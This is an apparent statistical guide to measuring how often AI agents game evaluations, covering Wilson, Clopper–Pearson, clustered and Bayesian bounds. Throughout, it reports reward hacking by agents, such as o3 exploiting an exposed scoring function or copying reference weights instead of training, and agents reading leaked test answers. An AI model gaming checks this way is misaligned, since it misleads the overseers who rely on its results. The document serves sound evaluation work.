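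In both examples, though, the interval fails because its lower limit is too high. The upper limits are sound, and for counts of up to three in 100 runs, Wilson's is within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact one. The undercoverage matters to someone who wants to show that an agent games *at least* a certain share of its runs, and the exact interval is safer for that purpose. However, its guarantee assumes that the binomial model is true, which is rarely certain for agent runs.

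### The dispute over the central limit theorem

The normal approximation is still common in AI evaluation, partly because it has credible support. Miller recommends it based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues argue against using it in small evaluations.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to test how often each kind of interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This made 80,000 datasets, and they repeated the whole exercise five times. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals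 also fell short of their stated coverage. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals came close to theirs at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals needlessly wide.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true rates, and only one in twenty of the simulated rates was below 5%. For rare gaming the shortfall is much larger, as the 87% and 63% in the table show. The simulation also favours the uniform-prior interval, because it drew its true rates from the same distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues tested cases where that assumption is wrong, using rates clustered around 17%, 50% and 83%, and rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but the problem faded quickly as the samples grew. A 95% success rate mirrors a 5% gaming rate, so these checks come close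 to the rare-event case but don't quite cover it.

Later work mostly agrees. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for a single pass/fail rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found Wilson's coverage mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but prefers the Agresti–Coull interval. This interval adds about two cases and two non-cases before applying the textbook formula, and for two cases in 100 it gives 0.1% to 7.4%. Some studies of gaming already report rates with Wilson intervals, including *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which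 examined groups of agents working together.

Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than the title of the later paper suggests. Miller's advice is for evaluations with "a large number of questions", and he suggests, in a separate argument about comparing models, that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for thousands of questions and say they don't dispute it where its assumptions hold. For a simple rate, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary, and Bowyer and colleagues consider its intervals overconfident. They disagree about small evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the theorem becomes safe, and argue that testers may as well use methods that work at any size.

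For rare gaming, a threshold on the number of runs would be misleading because the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the number of cases. An agent that games 0.2% of its runs will produce two cases, on average, in 1,000 runs. The approximate interval then covers the true rate about 86% of the time, no better than for a 2% rate in 100 runs. A common rule of thumb is to use the approximation only when at least five or ten cases are expected. By that standard, 1,000 runs are too few for this agent, although 100 would be plenty for one that games a third of the time.

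### How well two cases pin down the rate

For two cases in 100 runs, the exact interval is 0.24% to 7.0%. The upper limit is almost 30 times the lower one, although the interval looks fairly narrow in percentage points. Over the next 10,000 runs, these limits correspond to about 24 and 700 gamed runs, so the tester doesn't know the order of magnitude of the rate. With Wilson's interval, the ratio between the limits is smaller, but still nearly 13.

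McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue for judging such intervals by their relative margin of error, which is half the interval's width divided by the rate. A margin of 5 percentage points may be acceptable for a rate of 10%, but it is useless for a rate of 0.1%. Planning with a fixed margin can also make the sample far too small. For an expected rate of 1% and a margin of 4 points, the textbook formula gives a sample size of just 24. At this sample size, most samples contain no cases, and normal intervals contain the true rate only 21% of the time.

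To plan for a relative margin ε instead, one sets the textbook margin equal to ε times the rate and solves for n:

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = ε · p

n ≈ z²(1 − p)/(ε²p), with z = 1.96.

For a rate of 2% and a relative margin of 50%, n is 3.84 × 0.98/(0.25 × 0.02), or about 753 runs. The interval would then be roughly 1% to 3%. A relative margin of 10% would take about 18,800 runs. The formula requires a guess at the rate being measured, and if the guess is too high, the relative margin will be wider than planned. If the true rate is 1%, for example, the 753 runs give a relative margin of about 71%.

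Multiplying both sides of the formula by p gives the expected number of cases, np, which is about 3.84/ε² when p is small. A margin of 50% therefore requires about 15 cases and a margin of 10% about 380, however rare the gaming is.

McGrath and Burke suggest aiming for a relative margin of 50% or less and call anything above 100% unacceptable. The normal interval for two cases in 100 has a relative margin of 137%. They also show that an interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. With 20 observations and a true rate of 10%, Wilson's interval contains the true rate 95.7% of the time, but its average relative margin is 132%.

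McGrath and Burke claim that the choice of method matters much less when good relative precision is required. With a true rate of 1% and 1,800 observations, the normal approximation has 94.1% coverage and the Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals each have 95.4%. The methods differ most in samples too small for any of them to give a precise estimate. They still differ in the sample size they need. At the same 1% rate, McGrath and Burke calculate that Wilson's interval needs about 740 observations to reach, and then keep, coverage between 93% and 97% and a relative margin of 75% or less, while Clopper–Pearson needs 2,000 and the normal approximation 2,800.

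Relative precision is the right standard for estimating the gaming rate, but it is too strict when a tester only needs to know that the rate is below some limit. McGrath and Burke examine a COVID-19 vaccine trial in which 8 of 21,720 vaccinated people caught the disease after their second dose. The normal interval for that risk is 0.011% to 0.062%, and they question it because its relative margin is 69%. Their objection is fair if the aim is to estimate the risk, but the interval is precise enough to show that the risk was below 0.1%, as are the wider intervals from the other methods. Similarly, two gamed runs in 100 are decent evidence that an agent games less than 10% of the time, though not enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%.

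### One borderline run

All of these intervals take the count as given. When the count is two, a single disputed transcript can change the result considerably.

| Gamed runs in 100 | Estimate | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.18% to 5.4% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.24% to 7.0% | 0.55% to 7.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.62% to 8.5% | 1.0% to 8.5% |

The estimate halves if the reviewers decide that one of the two runs was not gaming, and rises by half if they decide that a third run was. With thirty cases in 100, reclassifying one run would change the estimate by only a thirtieth. Going from two cases to one divides the lower limit of the exact interval by almost ten but reduces the upper limit by less than a quarter.

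Disputed runs are common. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses a suspicion score with the same cut-offs as SWE-Marathon, 0.3 for an attempt and 0.85 for an exploit, and adds a third level for exploits that also earn the reward. An agent that searches for a solution file, finds nothing and then does the work honestly counts as a case only at the lowest level.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the measured rate of reward hacking depended on how it was defined. In one task, the data contained no real pattern to learn, and agents frequently read the test answers and used them to choose between candidate models. Under the judges' instructions, reading the answers was not in itself reward hacking, provided that the submitted solution did not incorporate the leaked answers and did no better than chance on fresh data. The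 judges classed 16.3% of the submissions on this task as reward hacking. A rule that counted any use of the test answers would have given a higher figure for the same runs.

Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, so they leave out uncertainty about whether a disputed run counts as gaming. A simple remedy is to compute the interval twice, counting the disputed run as gaming and then as not gaming, and report the full span. If one of two gamed runs in 100 is disputed, the count is either one or two, and the Wilson intervals together run from 0.18% to 7.0%. The upper limit is the same as for a count of two alone, but it is now 40 times the lower limit instead of 13 times.

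## Repeated runs of the same task

The intervals in the previous section assume that every run is independent, but testers often run an agent on the same task several times. The 2025 results for OpenAI's o3 show how badly that assumption can fail. METR found that o3 gamed about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, compared with 0.7% on HCAST, and the RE-Bench figure includes one task that o3 gamed in every run.

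Even within RE-Bench, METR found gaming in only three task families, not counting one task on which it couldn't tell deliberate rule-breaking from forgetfulness. According to a comment in the LessWrong forum discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, the RE-Bench result for o3 covers only five tasks, while the broader suite has almost 200. If o3 attempted the five equally often, the task that it always gamed contributed about 20 of the 30 percentage points, and two other tasks contributed the rest.

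METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench tasks more often because it could read the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. METR also mentions that the tasks may be harder and that the surrounding software was different. An exposed scoring function is visible on every attempt, so it would make all runs of a task more prone to gaming.

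*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, reports results for a single task, in which the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the final weights almost the same. The agent can cheat by copying the reference weights and skipping the training. A language-model judge flagged all ten of o3's runs, but three out of ten when the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification. An agent's rate on one task can therefore also lie well between 0 and 100%.

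o3 gamed all ten runs of that task, so its rate there is above 74% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that gives the zero-count bound (0.05^(1/10) is 0.74). Ten more gamed runs would raise this bound to 86%, but the tester would learn nothing more about other tasks. Similarly, a tenth clean run on a task with no obvious loophole is poor evidence about how the agent will behave on a task that has one.

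### How much a repeated run is worth

Statisticians call this tendency of runs on the same task to turn out alike clustering. They measure it with the intracluster correlation, ρ:

ρ = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The between-task variance measures how much the underlying rates differ from task to task, and the within-task variance measures how much the results of one task vary from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies this definition to agents' scores, with five runs of every task. It first discards runs that failed because the sandbox crashed or the credit ran out. A tester who counts gaming should do the same, because a run that crashed at the start would otherwise count as a run without gaming.

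If a run counts as 1 when it contains gaming and 0 when it doesn't, the chance that a run contains gaming, given that another run on the same task does, is p + ρ(1 − p). With a gaming rate p of 2%, this chance is 2% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.3, and 100% if ρ is 1. For o3 on RE-Bench, the rough assumptions above (five tasks with equal numbers of runs, one always gamed and two never) imply a ρ of at least about 0.6.

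Suppose a tester runs each task m times, for n runs in total. If the runs were independent, the observed share of gamed runs would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Clustering increases this, because each run is correlated with the m − 1 other runs on its task. The variance becomes

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to Kish, who worked on survey sampling. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would provide as much information. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 200 runs on 20 tasks provide as much information as about 54 independent runs. Repeating a task can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent runs, or about 3.3 in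 this example.

The evidence on ρ is better for ordinary success than for gaming. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently agents answered questions from GAIA, which tests general reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. With 64 attempts per question, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. At ten runs per task, these values would give design effects of about 3.7 to 8.

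One result from Mustahsan and colleagues can be used to check the formula. GPT-4o with web search answered the 53 questions in GAIA's easiest level 64 times each, for a total of 3,392 runs, and was right 22.7% of the time. Treating those runs as independent gives a 95% interval of ±1.4 percentage points. But ρ was 0.56, which makes the design effect about 36. An interval's width grows with the square root of the variance, so the correct interval should be about six times as wide, or ±8.5 points, which is close to the published ±8.7. Their recommended protocol, however, also includes the formula that treats all runs as independent, and a tester who used it would get the narrow interval.

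### A standard error that allows for clustering

When some runs do contain gaming, the tester can allow for clustering without estimating ρ separately. Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is result i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all results. For repeated runs, each task is a cluster, so the triple sum covers every pair of runs on the same task. A pair increases the sum if both results are on the same side of the average and decreases it if they are on opposite sides.

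Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. They differed most on DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. This is a design effect of 9.3, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading benchmark.

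The threefold figure comes from different questions about the same passage. In *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) wrongly attributes it to sampling the same item repeatedly. Repeated runs of one task can have a larger effect, such as the sixfold difference for GPT-4o.

The clustered standard error depends heavily on how the gamed runs are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks ten times each and games ten of the 200 runs, or 5%. The ordinary standard error is 1.5 points regardless of which runs are gamed. If all ten are on one task, the clustered standard error is 4.9 points. If they are on ten different tasks, it is 1.1 points, because the gamed runs are spread more evenly across tasks than would usually happen by chance.

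When every task has the same number of runs, the tester can get almost the same answer more easily by averaging the runs on each task and calculating an ordinary standard error from the 20 averages. This standard error is 5.0 points when one task has all the gaming. Miller recommends this method for repeated answers and warns against pooling them. Didenko and colleagues note that researchers call it "pseudoreplication" to pool repeated measurements as if they were independent.

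### Few tasks, and fewer with gaming

A clustered standard error corrects the width of the interval, but the usual interval built from it is still a normal approximation, so it has the same problem with rare events as the ordinary version. If all ten gamed runs come from one task, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative rates.

The interval also tends to be too narrow when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a standard minimum of about 50 clusters. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Their clusters are language models, but an evaluation with 20 tasks falls in the same range.

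The problem can be much worse for rare gaming, because most tasks contribute no cases. Suppose an agent games 5% of the tasks in a large pool on every run and never games the others. A tester who draws 20 tasks has a 36% chance of drawing none that the agent games, and the interval then runs from 0% to 0%. Across all draws, the clustered 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, and further repeats of the same tasks would not improve this.

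Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors performed badly in small samples. They simulated models with an overall success rate θ and drew each task's own rate from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). A small d means the tasks' rates differ widely, and ρ equals 1/(1 + d). They drew d from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so ρ was above 0.5 in about 63% of cases.

Neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval reached its stated coverage in small samples. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals didn't have the right coverage either, although with independent questions their coverage had been about right or higher than stated. Only a Bayesian interval based on the same model of clustering had the right coverage at all sample sizes. As with independent questions, the comparison favours the Bayesian method because it assumed the distributions that had generated the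 data. Its coverage stayed close to the target when Bowyer and colleagues repeated their checks with other values of θ, but those checks don't show how well the method works when its assumption about the amount of clustering is wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues say they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for such data, but survey statisticians have had a good candidate since 1998. Surveys often include several people from the same neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be alike, much like runs on the same task. In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, Korn and Graubard noted that analysts of complex surveys used the normal approximation even when very few people had answered yes, and proposed adapting the exact binomial interval instead.

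Their method divides n by the estimated design effect, reduces the result slightly further if there are few clusters, and scales down the count in proportion. It then puts both numbers into the Clopper–Pearson formula. In the example with ten gamed runs on one task, the design effect is 10, so 10 cases in 200 runs become 1 case in 20. Without the small extra reduction, the interval is 0.13% to 24.9%. Treating all 200 runs as independent would give 2.4% to 9.0%. The adapted interval is very wide, which is reasonable given that the tester has seen gaming on only one task. Some survey software still uses normal approximations by default. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* describes this default and the other intervals available for extreme proportions and small counts.

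### Why a count of zero hides the clustering

All of the non-Bayesian methods above estimate the amount of clustering from the data, which is impossible when no run contains gaming. Every result then equals the average, so every term in Miller's formula is zero, and so is the clustered standard error. Chandrahas's library uses a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, but when no task contains gaming, no resample does either. Korn and Graubard's method needs a design effect, the clustered variance divided by the ordinary variance, which here is zero divided by zero. At least one software version handles this by setting the effective sample size back to n, which is the most optimistic choice possible because it assumes no clustering.

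The tester can't estimate ρ from a sample with no gamed runs, because clustering shows up in how gamed runs are distributed among the tasks. The tester can instead estimate it from an earlier model's runs, assume a plausible value, or take the worst case, in which all runs of the same task count as one.

Miller recommends the first approach when planning an evaluation, using earlier data with many answers per question. Many answers are needed because a simple estimate from a few runs is too high. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, the estimate by Mustahsan and colleagues fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. Their formula treats some of the random variation between runs as a difference between tasks, and this error shrinks with more runs. The error at least makes the result more cautious, because it raises the bound.

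The earlier model must also have gamed often enough for a reliable estimate of ρ. Suppose it gamed in only two of 200 runs across 20 tasks. A standard estimate of ρ is then 0.11 if both runs are on the same task and about zero if they are on different tasks, so the estimate depends on which task a single run falls on.

Even a precise estimate of ρ may not carry over to a new model. On the same hard GAIA questions, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, both with web search. On FRAMES, ρ was instead lower for GPT-5 (0.50) than for GPT-4o (0.74). These figures are for correct answers, and ρ for gaming could well change more, because developers try to train their models not to game. Training might stop an agent from using the loopholes it used occasionally but not one that it uses every time.

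### Two hundred clean runs on twenty tasks

If an agent attempts 20 tasks ten times each and never games, treating the 200 runs as independent gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5%, on its gaming rate. This bound is valid for the agent's average rate over those 20 tasks, but it is too low for the larger pool the tasks came from, because the runs are clustered by task.

The quickest correction to that claim is to replace 200 with the effective sample size. At ρ = 0.3, close to the lowest value that Mustahsan and colleagues found, the effective sample size is 54 and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/54), or 5.4%.

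A more detailed calculation uses the beta-binomial model, the model of clustering in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. Each task has its own gaming rate, drawn from Beta(dp, d(1 − p)), and its runs are independent once that rate is fixed. The chance that all m runs on a task are clean is

(1 − dp/d) × (1 − dp/(d + 1)) × … × (1 − dp/(d + m − 1)), with d = 1/ρ − 1.

The first factor is 1 − p, the chance that the first run is clean. The later factors are closer to 1, because each clean run makes it more likely that the agent rarely games this task. For ρ = 0.3, d is 2.33. Raising the product for ten runs to the power of 20, for the 20 tasks, gives the chance that every run is clean. A spreadsheet can then find that this chance is 5% when p is 3.4%.

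| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 27 | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The two methods agree at both ends of the table and disagree in between. The design effect gives the right variance for the number of gamed runs, but a zero-count bound depends on the probability that this number is zero. A task that the agent games in nine of ten runs adds a lot to the variance, even though one gamed run would be enough to make the count nonzero.

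At a gaming rate of 3.4% and ρ = 0.3, the design effect treats ten runs on a task as 2.7 independent runs, which gives a 91% chance that all ten are clean. The beta-binomial model gives an 86% chance, equivalent to 4.3 independent runs. Over 20 tasks, the chance that every run is clean is 15% using the design effect and 5% using the beta-binomial model. If every run is clean, the 95% upper bound on the gaming rate is therefore 5.4% using the design effect, compared with 3.4% using the beta-binomial model.

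The beta-binomial bound depends on the shape of the beta distribution as well as on ρ, which determines only how much the tasks' rates vary. Other distributions with ρ = 0.3 give bounds from 2.0% to 4.7%. The lowest is for an agent that always games a very few tasks and has the same low rate on all the others, and the highest is for an agent that games some tasks about a third of the time and never games the rest. The design effect's 5.4% is above the bound for any distribution with this ρ. I think that makes it a reasonable shortcut when no run shows gaming, since nobody knows the true distribution and the extra caution is modest.

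A wrong value of ρ can distort the bound more than the choice between the two methods. The design effect gives a bound of 5.4% with GPT-4o's ρ of 0.30 from the hard GAIA questions, and 9.5% with GPT-5's ρ of 0.63. A tester who used GPT-4o's ρ for GPT-5 would report a bound that was far too low.

The tester can avoid choosing a value for ρ by assuming the worst case, ρ = 1. Suppose the tester keeps the first run on each task and discards the other nine. The 20 remaining runs are all clean, and they are independent if the tester drew the tasks independently. The bound of 13.9% therefore holds for any amount of clustering between runs of a task, but it ignores most of the data. If the 20 tasks came from only four templates, the tester would have to keep just one run per template, and the bound would rise to 53%.

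The CDC, the US public health agency, tells users of its national health survey not to publish a proportion if the actual sample size, or the effective sample size after accounting for clustering, is below 30. By that standard, 200 runs on 20 tasks would be too few if ρ were above 0.63.

The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues doesn't require choosing a single value of ρ. Their program draws 10,000 pairs of θ, the overall rate, and d from starting assumptions that treat every value of θ as equally likely. It weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts and takes the interval from the weighted draws. With θ as the gaming rate, these assumptions give a one-sided 95% upper bound between 8% and 9% for the 200 clean runs.

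That is more than twice the beta-binomial bound at ρ = 0.3, mainly because the starting assumptions favour strong clustering. The clean record raises the probability that ρ is above 0.5 from 63% to nearly 80%. The runs contain no direct sign of clustering, but for any given gaming rate, a clean record is more likely when the gaming is confined to a few tasks, because the tester may not draw any of them. A tester who assumed weaker clustering would get a smaller bound from the same 200 runs, so testers need to report the assumed distribution of d with the result.

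## What earlier evidence adds

The usual objection to the rule of three is that it ignores everything the tester knew beforehand. Its upper bound, 3/n, depends only on the number of clean runs. Suppose two new models each complete 100 runs without gaming. One replaces a model that gamed 2% of its runs on the same tasks, and the other replaces a model that gamed 30%. Both new models have a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.95%, although most testers would be more suspicious of the second.

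A Bayesian analysis combines earlier evidence with the test result. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each gaming rate was before the test. It multiplies the prior at each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean runs at that rate, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution after the test. Every limit in this section is a one-sided 95% upper limit, meaning that 95% of the posterior lies below it.

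### Three limits from the same 100 runs

With a uniform prior, the posterior density after n clean runs is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a statistics primer, integrates this from zero up to a limit b, which gives 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1). Setting that equal to 0.95 gives

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)),

or 2.9% for 100 clean runs.

Other beta priors are just as easy to use, because *n* clean runs turn Beta(*a*, *b*) into Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a common alternative to the uniform one. Winkler and colleagues interpret a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* cases in *a* + *b* trials, so a tester who expects the new model to resemble a predecessor with a 2% gaming rate might choose Beta(2, 98).

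| Prior | Equivalent earlier runs | Mean after 100 clean runs | Limit after 100 clean runs | Limit after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 gamed in 2 | 0.98% | 2.9% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | half a gamed run in 1 | 0.50% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| Predecessor, Beta(2, 98) | 2 gamed in 100 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 0.43% |

The limits differ because clean runs increase only b, leaving a at its prior value, which determines how much probability lies close to zero. Before the test, the chance of a gaming rate below 1% is 1% under the uniform prior, 6% under the Jeffreys prior and 26% under the predecessor prior. After 100 clean runs, the chances are 64%, 84% and 59%. The Jeffreys prior gives the highest chance after the test because its density rises without limit as the rate approaches zero, whereas the predecessor prior's density peaks at a rate of about 1% and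 falls to zero as the rate does.

With a count of zero, the choice of prior still matters after many runs, although more data usually makes it unimportant. The limit from the uniform prior stays about one and a half times as high as the limit from the Jeffreys prior, however many clean runs there are. The predecessor prior gives a lower limit than the uniform prior after 100 clean runs but a higher one after 1,000, because by then its two imaginary cases raise the limit more than its 98 imaginary clean runs lower it.

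Any limit below 2.95% also lacks the guarantee of the exact confidence bound. A tester who reports 1.9% is relying on the prior for the reduction from 2.95%.

### Could the rate be exactly zero?

These priors all assign zero probability to the agent never gaming, because they spread probability over a continuous range of rates. That probability stays zero after any number of clean runs.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the debate over this problem back to Laplace. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the next case will match the n cases so far is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which seems sensible, but the chance that a long series of further cases will all match is small. Augustus De Morgan calculated that after 100 matching cases, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all matching. He thought this conflicted with all our notions. In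 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving the general law that all cases match its own share of the prior probability, and Haldane worked out a specific rule in 1932.

Applied to gaming, their idea is to give "this agent never games" a prior probability of one half and divide the other half among positive rates. Under "never", a clean record is certain. If the alternative is a uniform spread of rates, the chance of 50 clean runs is 1/51, so the posterior probability of "never" is

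1/(1 + 1/51) = 51/52, or 98%.

If the alternative is instead a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 50 clean runs is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, and the posterior probability of "never" is 1/(1 + 0.605), or 62%. The choice also greatly affects predictions about the next thousand runs.

| Belief before the test | Probability of "never" after 50 clean runs | Probability that the next 1,000 runs are all clean | Gamed runs to expect in those 1,000 |
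|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform spread only | 0% | 5% | 19 |
| Half "never", half uniform spread | 98% | 98% | 0.4 |
| Half "never", half a 1% rate | 62% | 62% | 3.8 |

The 98% is so high because the uniform alternative treats gaming rates above 50% as being as likely as rates below 50%, and fifty clean runs are strong evidence against such high rates. They are only weak evidence against a 1% rate, so the result depends on how plausible small rates were relative to large ones before the runs.

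This can also happen when the alternative is spread over many rates. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider alternatives that put more weight near the general law, which here is "never". For gaming rates, these are Beta(1, α) distributions, and a clean record of n runs multiplies the odds in favour of "never" by n/α + 1. With α = 99, the alternative has an average rate of 1%, and 50 clean runs multiply the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability of "never" from 50% to 60%.

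Statisticians disagree about whether the prior should give a rate of exactly zero its own probability. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, propose their own version of such a prior. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, decided against one because the choice of that probability is subjective and would strongly influence the interval. In the example, if half the prior is on "never" and half is spread uniformly, "never" reaches 95% after only 18 clean runs, and the upper limit on the gaming rate is then 0%. The calculation is correct, but the result is as overconfident as the textbook interval.

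A rate of exactly zero is also hard to justify for a language model, because such models usually choose their output partly at random. It is believable mainly when the tasks leave nothing to exploit. A tester can instead calculate the posterior probability that the rate is below a small tolerance, as with the 1% threshold above.

### The argument over informative priors

Winkler and colleagues make the main case for using prior knowledge, arguing that no prior is neutral when the count is zero. They consider Beta(a, a) priors, which include the uniform and Jeffreys priors. For the 167 patients who received the new contrast agent, the upper limit is 1.8% with a = 1 and approaches zero as a shrinks. For 10 patients, it ranges from nearly zero to 23.8%, depending on a. These priors also put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a serious reaction to such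 an agent.

They propose starting from the old agent's known risk instead. They set the prior average for the new agent to that risk, 0.15%, and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits these assumptions. After the 167 patients, the upper limit is 0.11%. They also tried priors with the same average but very different strengths, and the limit never exceeded 0.4%.

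That prior is much more optimistic than it looks. Before anyone has received the new agent, it puts the probability that the agent's risk is below one in a million at about two thirds, although the old agent's risk was 1,500 in a million. This optimism comes from the shape of a beta distribution with a very small a, which puts most of the probability near zero, and nothing the doctors knew justifies it. Part of the drop from 1.8% to 0.11% therefore comes from the choice of distribution.

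In an example from *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), the true rate is 0.1% and the beta prior has exactly the right average and the weight of ten observations, yet the resulting intervals contain the true rate only about 10% of the time. A tester who chooses a prior by its average should therefore also check how much probability it gives to very low rates.

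Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen examined the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), they favoured the uniform prior among the neutral priors and showed that, of the common ones, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. This agreement is a good reason to choose the uniform prior if one trusts the rule, but it won't persuade someone who objects to the rule itself.

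They also correct a common misuse of the rule, treating three as the upper limit on the number of cases in a second experiment of the same size. Under a uniform prior, after 100 clean runs, the chance of more than k gamed runs in the next 100 is about (1/2)^(k+1). The chance of at most three is about 94%, just short of 95%, and the chance of at most four is 97%. They suggest a "Rule of Four" for such forecasts.

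Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for language model evaluations so that only the benchmark results determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can give a narrower interval, but point out that testers rarely know the true prior information needed to get the best one.

For a published gaming rate, Bowyer and colleagues' argument seems stronger, because readers may not share the developer's confidence in its own model. Winkler and colleagues are more convincing about private decisions, such as whether to pay for more runs, where ignoring relevant knowledge makes the decision worse and nobody else has to accept the prior.

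### Borrowing from an older model

The most obvious source of prior knowledge is the previous model's record on the same tasks. Using it at full weight means treating the old runs as if the new model had produced them. If the predecessor gamed two runs in 100, this gives Beta(2, 98) without a starting prior, or Beta(3, 99) with a uniform one. Starting from Beta(3, 99), 100 clean runs by the new model give an upper limit of 3.1%, slightly higher than the 2.9% from the new runs alone, so the record of a predecessor that gamed occasionally does little to help show that its successor doesn't.

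A clean predecessor makes far more difference. If the old model had 1,000 clean runs and the new one has 100, the same method gives a limit of 0.27%. Almost all of the evidence then comes from the old model, so the claim depends on whether the two models are alike.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), considers this problem for safety-critical software, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. They regard the old system's record as relevant when the new system does the same job in the same environment, but warn that similarity is hard to demonstrate for software. For agents, "the same environment" should include the tasks, the prompt, the surrounding software and the method of detecting gaming. A warning in the prompt can sharply reduce gaming, as it did for o3, so a predecessor's rate under one prompt is a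 poor guide to its successor's rate under another.

Training can make an old model's gaming rate a poor guide to a new model's, even when everything else stays the same. The developer may have trained the new model not to game, or a more capable model may find loopholes that the old one missed. Knowledge about the tasks carries over more easily. If the old model found a way to read the answer file and nobody has fixed it, the loophole is still there for the new model.

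Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old model's distribution as the prior is too optimistic after a clean test, even for someone certain that the new model is better. The old distribution may include high failure rates, which clean runs quickly rule out. But if the new system is only moderately better in those cases, its failure rate could be low enough that clean runs don't rule it out. In one of their examples, the assessor is certain that the new system is better, the old system's average failure rate is about 0.1%, and the new system passes 100,000 tests. The worst-case expected failure rate is then 0.0026%, about three times the figure from using the old distribution as the prior. The difference can be minor in a small evaluation. With Beta(2, 98) as the old distribution and 100 clean runs, the worst case raises the expected gaming rate from 1.00% to 1.07%.

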